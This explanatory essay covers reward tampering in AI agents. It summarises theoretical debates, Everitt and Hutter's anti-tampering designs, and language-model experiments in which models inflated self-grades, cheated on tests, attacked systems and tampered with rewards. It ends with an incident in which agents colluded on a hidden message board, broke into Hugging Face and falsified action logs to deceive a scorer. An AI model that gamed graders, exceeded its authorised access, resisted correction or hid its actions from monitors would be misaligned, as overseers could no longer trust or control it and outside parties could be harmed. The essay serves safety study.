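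Steven Byrnes replied that the agent might never seize control of its reward. If reward and task match in its early experience, it may come to want the task. Once it is clever enough to understand its situation, it could avoid any experience that would change what it wants. Christiano thought this would require an almost perfect match between reward and task. Neither had experimental evidence, and both effects could be real. Small errors in the graders' judgement push the agent towards wanting reward only if it sometimes gives answers that exploit those errors.

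### Cohen's reply

In the interview, Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward" and going back to the agent that plays unfamiliar video games. To play a new game well, the agent has to treat something it sees, such as the score, as information about what it should do, and it can interfere with anything it sees. Cohen doesn't mind whether one says that the agent wants to win at chess or that it believes reward comes from winning at chess, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The second makes it clearer that the agent must have a huge bias against other hypotheses about its reward.

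He also finds it hard to believe that a machine could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He says evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have made men eager to use them. A training program with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and correct the agent's behaviour in advance.

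Cohen's reply is strongest for machines that have to learn new goals from feedback while they work, and weaker for machines that receive no more rewards after training. He accepts that such machines exist but expects them to be less useful for some jobs.

Even for the video-game player, using the score as evidence is different from wanting the score. Someone learning an unfamiliar board game may watch the points to find out what counts as good play, but usually won't cheat to get more of them. If they want to play well, they can't learn how well they are playing from points they awarded themselves. Cohen's argument depends on the learning method producing an agent that wants points however it gets them. An agent will want points in this way if its program selects actions by predicted reward, as in the formal model, but a network shaped by past rewards may work differently.

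An agent that doesn't want reward may still want control of the button. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI would probably seize the button to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. If he's right, the robot that wants tidy floors would lock people out just as the reward-maximising robot would, but it would keep collecting rubbish.

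### The dispute since 2022

Later discussion has mostly been about which kinds of training produce reward-seekers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question, after the writer Gwern told Turner that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward.

Byrnes argues in *Reward button alignment* that designers could produce such an agent on purpose. He compares a reward button to an addictive drug, which a person or animal will want again after a few doses. Once the machine wanted the button pressed, its owners could promise to press it in return for a better solar cell or a million dollars. He agrees that this is a bad plan, because a sufficiently powerful machine would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could turn the machine off. He accepts Turner's view that training doesn't always make machines want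 reward, and Cohen's view of what a powerful machine would do if it wanted reward.

Turner's 2022 essay left open what happens when training starts from a language model, a program that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. He has since said that this starting point makes reward-seeking more likely than he used to think. His rubbish robot couldn't think about reward early in its training, so there were no such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has already learned about reward from text before it receives any, including the idea that clever machines try to get as much reward as they can.

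Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a language model into a reward optimiser. He argues that most of what people call reward hacking in these models is finding an unintended way to pass a test, which doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Even a model that writes about wanting a high reward might only mean that it wants to do well, or might want the reward as a means to something else. Experiments on language models, including those in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, are beginning to provide evidence on part of this question.

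### Removing a harmless way to fail

If machines that hack their own reward do go idle, a machine with a dangerous goal might disable itself before doing much harm. Some participants in these debates have therefore suggested that research into preventing tampering could make matters worse. Suppose that out of 100 badly designed machines, 60 would hack their reward and stop, while 40 would pursue a harmful goal. A method that made all of them uninterested in tampering, without improving their goals, would leave all 100 pursuing harmful goals. A machine that can easily hack its reward also has little reason to become more intelligent, so removing the easy hacks might allow it to develop further. Those who suggest this call it speculative, and no one has shown that anywhere near 60 in 100 machines would stop.

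The model of guarding a reward suggests that a smaller share of machines would become harmlessly idle as they grew more capable, because they would be better at noticing threats and at building defences without alarming anyone. Even a machine that shut down its own thinking might first build a helper to protect the computer that stored its reward, and the helper could keep acquiring energy after the original had stopped. If Turner is right about training, many machines would want something other than reward and would refuse to hack themselves, so they would never become idle in this way.

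Refusing to study tampering probably wouldn't preserve this safety valve either. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that holds a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, so its engineers will fix the fault whether or not safety researchers help them. They may be able to make the robot value the state of the floor, as Hibbard proposed. If they only block that one trick, a robot that still pursues the reward will look for another, and it will do better with one the engineers don't notice.

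## Reward functions designed so that tampering does not pay

A capable enough machine may find a way around encryption or isolation of its reward function, just as it may get around defenses that block one trick at a time. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter instead looked for agents that would gain nothing by tampering, however good at it they became. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for the version published in 2021.

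### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what when an agent makes decisions. Squares represent the agent's decisions, and circles represent events or facts about the world. Diamonds, called utility nodes, represent whatever the agent is trying to maximise. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

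The diagram for a student of Spanish who wants high marks has a square for how he spends the evening and a utility node for his mark. One chain of arrows runs from the square through his knowledge of Spanish and his exam paper to the mark. A shorter chain runs from the square through the grade book to the mark. The diagram for a student who wants to speak Spanish has the same other nodes, but its utility node is attached to her knowledge of Spanish, and no arrow leads there from the grade book.

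An agent can affect only what is causally downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to affect something only if one of its utility nodes is further downstream. For example, changing a grade book can be an instrumental goal only for an agent whose decisions can affect the grade book and whose utility depends on it.

Everitt and Hutter say that an agent has a tampering incentive when it can affect part of the reward process and that part leads to a utility node by some route other than the agent's own later decisions. A noticeboard that only informs a student's next decision does not meet this condition. The student may want the noticeboard to be accurate, but he has no reason to falsify it, since he would only mislead himself.

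If the diagram is right and has no such route, the agent has no reason to tamper. If it has one, the agent may have a reason to tamper, but whether it does depends on its abilities and training.

### An ordinary agent asks the fool

The toy world of rocks and diamonds, where tiles on the floor hold the settings of the reward function, is the running example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent receives:

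reward = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area

The settings start at 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which reflects what the user wants. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent earns 1 − 1, or 0. Stepping on the tile for rocks changes their setting to 1, so the same two objects then earn it 2. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's move through the setting to the reward, so an agent that simply maximises reward has an incentive to tamper.

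In another version, the agent learns the settings from people. An expert gives it correct feedback, while a fool is happy with anything. In a simplified case from an appendix, the fool always asks for rocks. The user wants diamonds, the expert has just said so, and the agent has two actions left. Trying to collect a diamond works a quarter of the time, and trying to collect a rock always works. The agent earns 1 each time it collects what the expert or the fool most recently asked for.

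Trying for a diamond twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 0 + 1, or 1. The agent therefore asks the fool, and the user gets no diamonds.

With n actions left, looking for diamonds is worth 0.25n and asking the fool first is worth n − 1, so asking the fool is better whenever at least two actions remain. If the agent found a diamond on 90 per cent of its attempts, asking the fool would be better only with more than ten actions left. An agent that is better at finding diamonds needs a longer job before asking the fool becomes the better choice, but a long enough job will make it so unless the agent never fails.

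Everitt and Hutter also imagine a program that looks after a company's computers and notices that a number in memory matches its own reward. It raises the number far beyond the normal range. Then, using skills from its security training, it starts encrypting the whole system with its own key, locking out its owners so that nothing can lower the number again.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

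An agent can avoid the fool by scoring every future step with its current reward function, rather than the one in force at that step. The current function rewards diamonds, and a plan to ask the fool and collect a rock produces none, so the plan scores 0. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. Omohundro's chess machine reasons the same way when it leaves its counter alone.

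To judge plans by its present reward function, an agent must be able to look up the reward for a situation it has not been in. This is often feasible, because the function is usually a program on a nearby computer. But many agents that plan ahead learn to predict rewards from those they have already received. If such an agent accidentally crosses the tile that changes the reward for rocks a few times, it may learn that its rewards go up afterwards and start crossing it deliberately. An agent that plans must therefore also use the present function to evaluate its plans, because its own forecast of future rewards will include the gains from tampering.

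The agent also needs to predict what it will do after its reward function changes. A time-inconsistency-aware (TI-aware) agent foresees that its behaviour will change, like the realistic agent in the theorems on self-modification, while a TI-unaware agent ignores this change, like the ignorant agent in those theorems.

Suppose the fool has reached the agent first, so that it is collecting rocks for a user who wants diamonds. It has three actions left, and the expert is coming to correct it. Its current reward function gives 1 for each rock and 0 for diamonds. A TI-aware agent expects to look for diamonds once the expert has corrected it, so it spends one action running away and can still collect two rocks. A TI-unaware agent expects to keep collecting rocks even after the correction, so it values staying at 3 and running away at only 2. It stays, the expert corrects it, and it looks for diamonds.

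Everitt and Hutter describe a similar chase in which the TI-aware agent protects whatever setting it has. It runs from both people at first. If the expert catches it, it then flees only from the fool, and if the fool catches it, it then flees only from the expert.

The TI-aware design therefore removes the agent's reason to hack its own reward function, but gives it a reason to stop its owners from correcting that function. This is another case of goal preservation, which is useful against hackers and accidents. An agent can resist hackers and still accept correction only if it can recognise which changes come from its owners.

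The TI-unaware agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't help people correct it either. It will walk across the tile for rocks if that is the shortest route, although this reverses its own goal. It won't repair a broken link through which people send it corrections. It may also start a process that nobody can stop. In one example, the user wants a million diamonds and the agent can launch a diamond-making process that will never end. Even if the agent knows that the user will object after the first million, it launches the process because its current reward function counts every diamond. When the user later changes the function, the agent accepts the change, but the process continues to make diamonds.

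A designer could penalize stepping on the tiles or starting irreversible processes. This is easy in a small grid, but the designer of a machine with access to the real world would have to anticipate far more ways of causing trouble. Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether anyone can write or train a reward function that reliably covers them.

Designers may also get one version when they intended the other. The learning method SARSA scores an action by what the agent actually does next, so it may produce a TI-aware agent. Q-learning scores the action as if the agent will take the best action next, so it may produce a TI-unaware one.

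### Learning from people without steering them

A TI-aware agent is a bad choice if people are still teaching it what they want, because it will try to stop them. A TI-unaware agent has no reason to seek out people who give it bad feedback, but it may meet them by chance. It will usually learn the right goal only if good feedback is much easier to find than bad feedback.

Another design, which Everitt and Hutter call uninfluenceable reward modelling, ties the agent's reward directly to what the user wants. The agent never observes this and has to infer it from feedback. It knows that the fool asks for rocks whatever the user wants, so his answer is not evidence of the user's wishes and cannot raise the value the agent assigns to rocks.

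Suppose this agent has had no feedback and thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. With the success rates in the appendix, collecting rocks straight away is worth an average of 0.5 per action. If the agent asks the expert first, each later action is worth 1 if the answer is rocks and 0.25 if it is diamonds, which averages 0.625. Asking uses up one action, so asking first gives a higher expected total if the agent has more than five actions left. The agent then has a reason to find the expert and keep the expert able to answer, and a reason not to start an endless diamond machine before asking.

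All of this depends on the agent having correct assumptions about how feedback is produced. The designer has to supply these assumptions, because the agent never sees the user's real wishes and so can't check the feedback against them. If the agent trusts the fool as much as the expert, it may ask both and average their answers. It may then become confident in the wrong goal and stop seeking further correction.

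Everitt and Hutter offer a variation in which the agent works out what feedback it would have received if it had followed a safe policy, such as one trained to modest ability in a closed simulation. In the grid world, a safe policy that stays in the left half of the map meets the expert but never the fool. The agent can visit the fool as often as it likes without changing what that feedback would have been. To work out the feedback, the agent still needs an accurate model of people. In case the model is bad, they suggest making the agent ignore the effects of later changes to it, so that the agent won't resist people who try to fix the model.

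Feedback is also harder to corrupt if it isn't about the agent's current action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, where the agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, which it picks independently.

Suppose a robot cleans half the time and tampers half the time, and tampering makes every approval read 1 during that step. An honest supervisor would give cleaning 0.7 and tampering 0. In ordinary training, cleaning gets 0.7 and tampering gets 1, so the robot learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the supervisor is asked about an action chosen independently of the one the robot takes. A question about cleaning then gets 0.7 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.85. A question about tampering gets 0 or 1 equally often, for an average of 0.5. The corruption raises both averages,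 but cleaning still scores higher, so the robot learns to clean.

Uesato and colleagues report that the method also worked in three-dimensional simulations where tampering was possible. But in the invented example, it could fail if the robot corrupted only the answers to questions about tampering. Cleaning would then average 0.7, while the average for tampering would equal the share of the time the robot already tampered. If that share was above 70 per cent, training would make the robot tamper more.

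### Rewards computed from beliefs

An agent may falsify the inputs to its reward function instead of tampering with the function or its teachers. In a third version of the grid world, the agent and the reward function both see only the nine squares at and around the agent's position. Visiting a special tile covers one of those squares with a fake diamond, like a small picture taped in front of a camera. The agent can get the most reward without moving any real diamonds, by covering all nine squares and then walking to the goal area. The fakes will block its view, so it should first scout the route carefully and memorise it.

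Using the present reward function to judge plans doesn't help, because that function would also receive the fake images. In principle, the agent could judge plans by how its camera works now, before it has covered the squares. But a designer would have to give the agent a full description of how the world produces each image, which is much harder than giving it access to a computer program.

A model-based utility function of the kind Hibbard proposed removes the incentive to tamper, because it evaluates the agent's model of the world rather than its raw observations. An agent that blocked its own view with fake diamonds would know they weren't real, so it would gain nothing from them and would prefer to keep its view clear.

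Such an agent also has no incentive to give itself false beliefs about its success. Suppose it can either put three diamonds in the goal area or edit its memory so that it will later believe there are ten. It chooses the first plan because it now believes that plan will produce three diamonds and the memory edit will produce none. If the designer instead scored plans by what the agent expects to believe later, it would choose the memory edit, because it would expect to believe there were ten diamonds rather than three.

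As with Hibbard's design, the designer still has to tie the reward to the right things in the agent's model, and the agent may choose plans that its model overrates. Everitt and Hutter expect overrated plans to be less dangerous than tampering, because an agent that plans with false predictions will usually be ineffective.

The designs also rely on the assumption that time passes in fixed steps. An agent that could make the steps come faster while it was earning a high reward might increase its total reward without tampering with the reward function, the feedback or the sensors. Turning the designs into practical learning methods and testing them was left to later work.

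### Treating the reward as evidence

Yampolskiy's list of defences includes a proposal by Daniel Dewey that an agent should learn its utility function. The agent starts with a large pool of possible functions and gives each a probability, which it revises as it observes the world. Yampolskiy objects that the agent may learn to value the wrong thing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Everitt and Hutter, warns that such an agent may also do this deliberately, by altering what it observes so that the evidence favours a goal that is easier to satisfy.

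Value reinforcement learning tries to prevent tampering. The agent treats each reward as evidence about its owner's values. For every situation it might bring about, it predicts both the reward that its sensor will report and the reward that its owner's values would produce, given what it knows about them so far. If nothing has interfered with the sensor, the two predictions should agree.

Suppose a chess agent could rig its sensor to report a win whatever happens on the board. The first prediction is that it will certainly receive the reward for winning, while the second might be that there is only a 1 per cent chance its owner counts a rigged sensor as a win. Because the agent may not take any action that could lead to such a disagreement, nobody has to give it a list of forbidden tricks.

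For the remaining actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the expected value reduces to:

value of an action = sum over every situation and utility function of P(situation, given the action) × P(utility function) × utility of the situation

The reported reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by raising it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Similarly, people who open a fridge may learn that it contains milk, but they can't expect that deciding to look will make milk more likely to be there.

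Only the restriction keeps the agent from tampering. Without it, the agent would treat a rigged reward as real evidence of what its owner wants and conclude that its owner likes rigged sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that it would then value every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximising agent does.

How to give the agent suitable starting beliefs remains an open question. The rule requires the two predictions to match exactly in every honest situation, so if a real machine's forecasts were off by 1 per cent, it would forbid ordinary chess moves. A designer could allow small differences, but the agent might then find a way to tamper within that margin. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

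### Yampolskiy's other defences

Most of Yampolskiy's other defences try to restrict an agent that may still gain by tampering. The simplest is to hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function, as Lenat did when he protected part of Eurisko's code. Yampolskiy points out that evolution has left some regions of the human genome almost unchanged, as if they were too important to alter. He expects the method to work for machines less capable than people, but a superintelligent machine might break the protection or get someone else to do it. It might also pressure its designers if it realised they had shut it out on purpose. He adds that an agent may be less capable without access to its reward function.

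Hardwiring the function avoids that last objection, because an agent can still consult a function that it can't change. Current-RF optimisation requires the agent to consult its function, so hiding the function to prevent tampering would rule out one of the better ways of removing the motive for tampering.

A more lenient method lets the agent edit its reward function but restores the original after a fixed time. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.7 per step for honest work and 1 per step under a hacked function, and each edit takes one step without reward. If the function resets every 100 steps, the agent averages 0.99 by hacking it again each time. The designer would have to reset it at least every three steps for honest work to yield more reward. An agent that judged plans by its present function would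 have no reason to make the first edit. If it made one by mistake, however, it would then judge plans by the edited function and try to prevent the reset.

Revulsion is a built-in dislike of changing the reward function, and Yampolskiy expects it to fail for much the same reasons as hiding the function. If the dislike is a penalty inside that function, the agent can delete it. With the same rewards, each hacked step earns 0.3 more than an honest one, so the gains outweigh a single tampering penalty of 5 after 17 steps. The penalty therefore deters an agent only if it is impatient, and otherwise delays it. A current-utility agent would respect the penalty for longer, since it would judge the deletion by the function that contains the penalty.

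Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method alters an agent's utility function so that a particular event makes no difference to its score. Suppose an agent expects 60 points if its owners leave its goal alone and 10 if they change it. The designer can add 50 points whenever the owners make the change. The agent then expects 60 either way and has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. The agent will resist the change if the designer adds only 45 points and try to provoke it if the designer adds 55.

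Even with the right sum, an indifferent machine, like the TI-unaware agent, has no reason to keep its off switch working or to protect its goal from an accident. Yampolskiy objects that indirect actions and other agents could get around the arrangement. For example, a machine indifferent to changes in its own goal might still build a helper with the old goal if the designer's adjustment doesn't cover helpers.

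Competition might also eliminate machines that hack themselves. Yampolskiy suggests that they would stagnate while other machines improved and took the available resources. He doubts that this would work for superintelligent machines, because one of them might gain control of everything and face no competitors. A hacked machine that gathers energy and computing power to guard its reward could also compete very well. Competition also does not favour the goals that designers intended. Miller and colleagues argued in their work on bargaining that strong competition may push machines towards goals that help them survive it.

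### Detecting a change from behaviour

Finally, Yampolskiy suggests looking for signs that an agent's reward function has already changed. This is most useful when an enemy has reprogrammed a robot, since a design that removes the robot's own motive for tampering doesn't stop anyone else from tampering with it. He proposes behavioural profiling, in which an observer records how an agent normally acts and looks for deviations. He had worked on similar methods for recognising automated players in online games.

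Even a good profile would raise many false alarms if hacked robots were rare. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has a changed goal, and the profile catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 20 normal robots for every hacked one, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be right. Robots that learn also change their habits for good reasons, which makes normal behaviour harder to define.

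How much an observer can see depends on how the change affected the agent's subgoals. People would soon notice a cleaning robot that stopped cleaning. A robot that now works for a burglar may clean every room as before, because it needs to stay in the house, and differ only in the time it spends near the safe. A robot that is building defences around its reward may look even more normal, since it does best if nobody inspects it. A TI-aware robot would also guard the new function as it had guarded the old one, so it would have a reason to imitate its former behaviour while its owners could still change it back.

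## Language models that go after the score

Most of Everitt and Hutter's designs give an agent a reward function that it can use to compare plans. A language model has no such function. It is a large network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and the scores used to train it come from outside the network, after it has acted.

### How training uses a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a computer program, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score. The grader may be automatic tests, a person or another model. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

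Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. Two fail the tests and score 0, and two pass and score 1, so the average is 0.5. Training strengthens whatever the model did in the two attempts that beat the average, and it does so equally even if one solved the problem and the other passed the tests without solving it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces reward hacking to the use of stand-ins for what developers want. Developers reward passing tests in place of working code, and good user ratings in place of helpful conversation.

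A model's network usually stays fixed after release, and the model no longer receives a score for its answers. It is therefore not obvious that a released model has a utility function, or that its training score would be that function. For the score to be its utility function, training would have to produce a model that aims at scores, and Turner doubted that it would.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking in language models by giving them contrasting beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). For example, researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders prefer short answers and another that graders prefer long ones. If each copy then shifted its answers toward the length it had been taught graders prefer, the model would probably be aiming partly at the graders' approval.

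### Models that mark their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested what happens when a model sets its own score. The paper, by David Africa and Hans Ting, starts with a lemma about any agent that can control its reward channel. The lemma assumes that:

1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. One action always produces an expected reward of 1, whatever state the world is in.
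3. No honest action produces an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
4. The agent can take the tampering action in every state.

Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises reward should always tamper. If it tampers at every step, it receives 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as it can, it receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. If r is 0.7 and γ is 0.9, constant tampering earns 10, and one honest step followed by tampering earns at most 9.7. The difference does not depend on γ, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should tamper.

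The fourth assumption is the easiest to break in practice, because owners can switch off a machine they catch tampering. Suppose each act of tampering carries some chance that the agent never receives another reward. In the same example, working honestly forever is worth 7, and tampering is better only if that chance is below about 4.8 per cent. The lemma also describes the best strategy, which a training method may not find.

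Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the "Control" condition, the reward was an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded itself between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

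On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy in the Control condition was about 0.20. Africa and Ting defined grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, grade inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. The model's control over its own reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 on summaries. The other 0.55 is overconfidence that appeared even when a high grade brought no reward.

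Some of that overconfidence may come from the metric. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily wrong.

Neither model needed to know that its grades controlled its training. Suppose a model grades itself and its recent rewards average 0.6. Training will make a grade of 0.9 more likely next time and a grade of 0.4 less likely, so its grades will drift upwards even without that knowledge. In this respect it is more like Eurisko's H59, which got a high worth by signing other rules' discoveries, than like the student with the password to the grade book.

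Training in the Selfgrade condition also reinforces any summary that came with a high grade, whether or not the summary was good. Doing the task well no longer earned any reward, and Llama mostly abandoned it. This is the clearest case of tampering leading a language model to neglect its original task. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training did not remove that ability.

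Keeping a model's self-grades out of its reward is a simpler method related to decoupled approval. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### What a model learns by cheating

A model that cheats on coding tests might cheat only there, or it might become less trustworthy in general. Anthropic studied an early version of this question in a controlled setting in 2024 and found that models which had learned milder ways of gaming their training occasionally went on to alter their own reward.

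MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's real training. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it hints about how to cheat, and trained it on these tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at the same point in training it began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with people who meant harm, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up on this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code and some of their models.

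MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when the training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded actions could be identical in both cases, so the model must have learned something from how the training described them. Similarly, people who bluff at poker don't usually conclude that they are liars, because the game allows bluffing.

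Giving a model this permission in advance seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by ending the program before any of them ran or by writing in the expected answers. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

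Teaching a model good values first doesn't stop it from learning to cheat either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers gave some versions character training, which tries to give a model a consistent set of values, and then had all the versions practise on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The versions with character training learned to cheat too. The researchers measured this partly with problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating.

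In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model about the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They nicknamed the model Hacker-Opus. In simulations of cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared to be real and attacked anyway. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave dangerous advice about weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

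Hacker-Opus behaved well when it saw no grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape when someone urged it to. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that a grader would score the result and making the grader easy to see.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025 | Hacker-Opus, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
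| Starting point | A model that had only learned to predict text | A model about the size of Claude Opus |
| Training | Real coding tasks, with hints about how to cheat | 80 real environments open to cheating |
| Later misbehaviour | Malicious goals, help for people who meant harm, pretended agreement, sabotage of research | Simulated attacks, reward tampering and attempts to evade monitoring, in pursuit of a score |
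| Where the misbehaviour stopped | It disappeared when the training described cheating as acceptable | It was largely absent where the model saw no grader |

Both experiments rewarded cheating, but the first model misbehaved widely, while the second misbehaved to raise its score. The starting models, the hints and the amount of training all differed, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results. Hacker-Opus is the better evidence that training can create something like a reward-maximising agent. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it behaved differently when a grader was present. But Anthropic found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or to collect reward after the current task. This matches what the theoretical model of reward guarding predicts for a very impatient agent.

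Some models learn to cheat less readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3, the model family they used, tends not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. When they trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss family carried the habit over much more easily.

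### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. During the tests, many agents left their test environment, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers.

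METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were doing. Two staff members of METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

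Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw that the agent was supposed to use gave no access to the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work on a task for longer.

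Within four hours, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task by calculating the flag without attacking the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not included this check, so an agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed.

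### Answers, the scorer or a cover story

Early accounts said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through the company's data for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report in August similarly described the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might show how the scorer graded them. This explanation fits the agents' situation better than a search for solutions does. They could already calculate the flags, so a list of flags would have been of little use, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Still, OpenAI reports that agents in several tests inferred that Hugging Face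 might hold solutions, so some may have gone there for answers and others to learn about the scorer.

Greenblatt's summary emphasizes the agents' efforts to hide their cheating. He writes that after finding their general method, the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. This motive is compatible with the one METR describes, because an agent that wants to pass off a calculated flag as an honest one needs to know what the scorer checks. The agents explored three main ways to trick the scorer: replacing the program they were supposed to attack with an easier version, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading itself.

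The agent's motive affects whether the incident counts as reward tampering. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, separates tampering from "leakage", in which an agent gets answers from information near the task. Stealing solutions from Hugging Face would have been leakage. A false record of the agent's actions would corrupt an input to the reward process, as a picture held in front of a camera does.

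At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small tests. Their stated purpose was always to deceive the automatic scorer rather than a person. METR says the changes reached the transcripts it received, while OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither organisation explains the difference.

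METR had access to the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of a motive than a list of the computers they broke into. But it had only six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR's reviewers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

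### What the agents did for a pass

During the first hours on the message board, most of the agents' messages were about legitimate solutions. By 10 July most were about ways to deceive the scorer. The agents had stopped looking for honest solutions because they thought none existed, a belief that would have made honest work useless even to an agent that couldn't cheat. In the argument about hacked goals, by contrast, an agent loses interest in its task because it has already secured its reward by tampering, which these agents had not yet done.

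Other instrumental behaviour increased greatly. Agents obtained internet access and control over more computers to get a pass on a test. They built shared tools and divided the work among themselves. One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and traced assignments in 9 of them back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for who could change shared files and how others could veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them.

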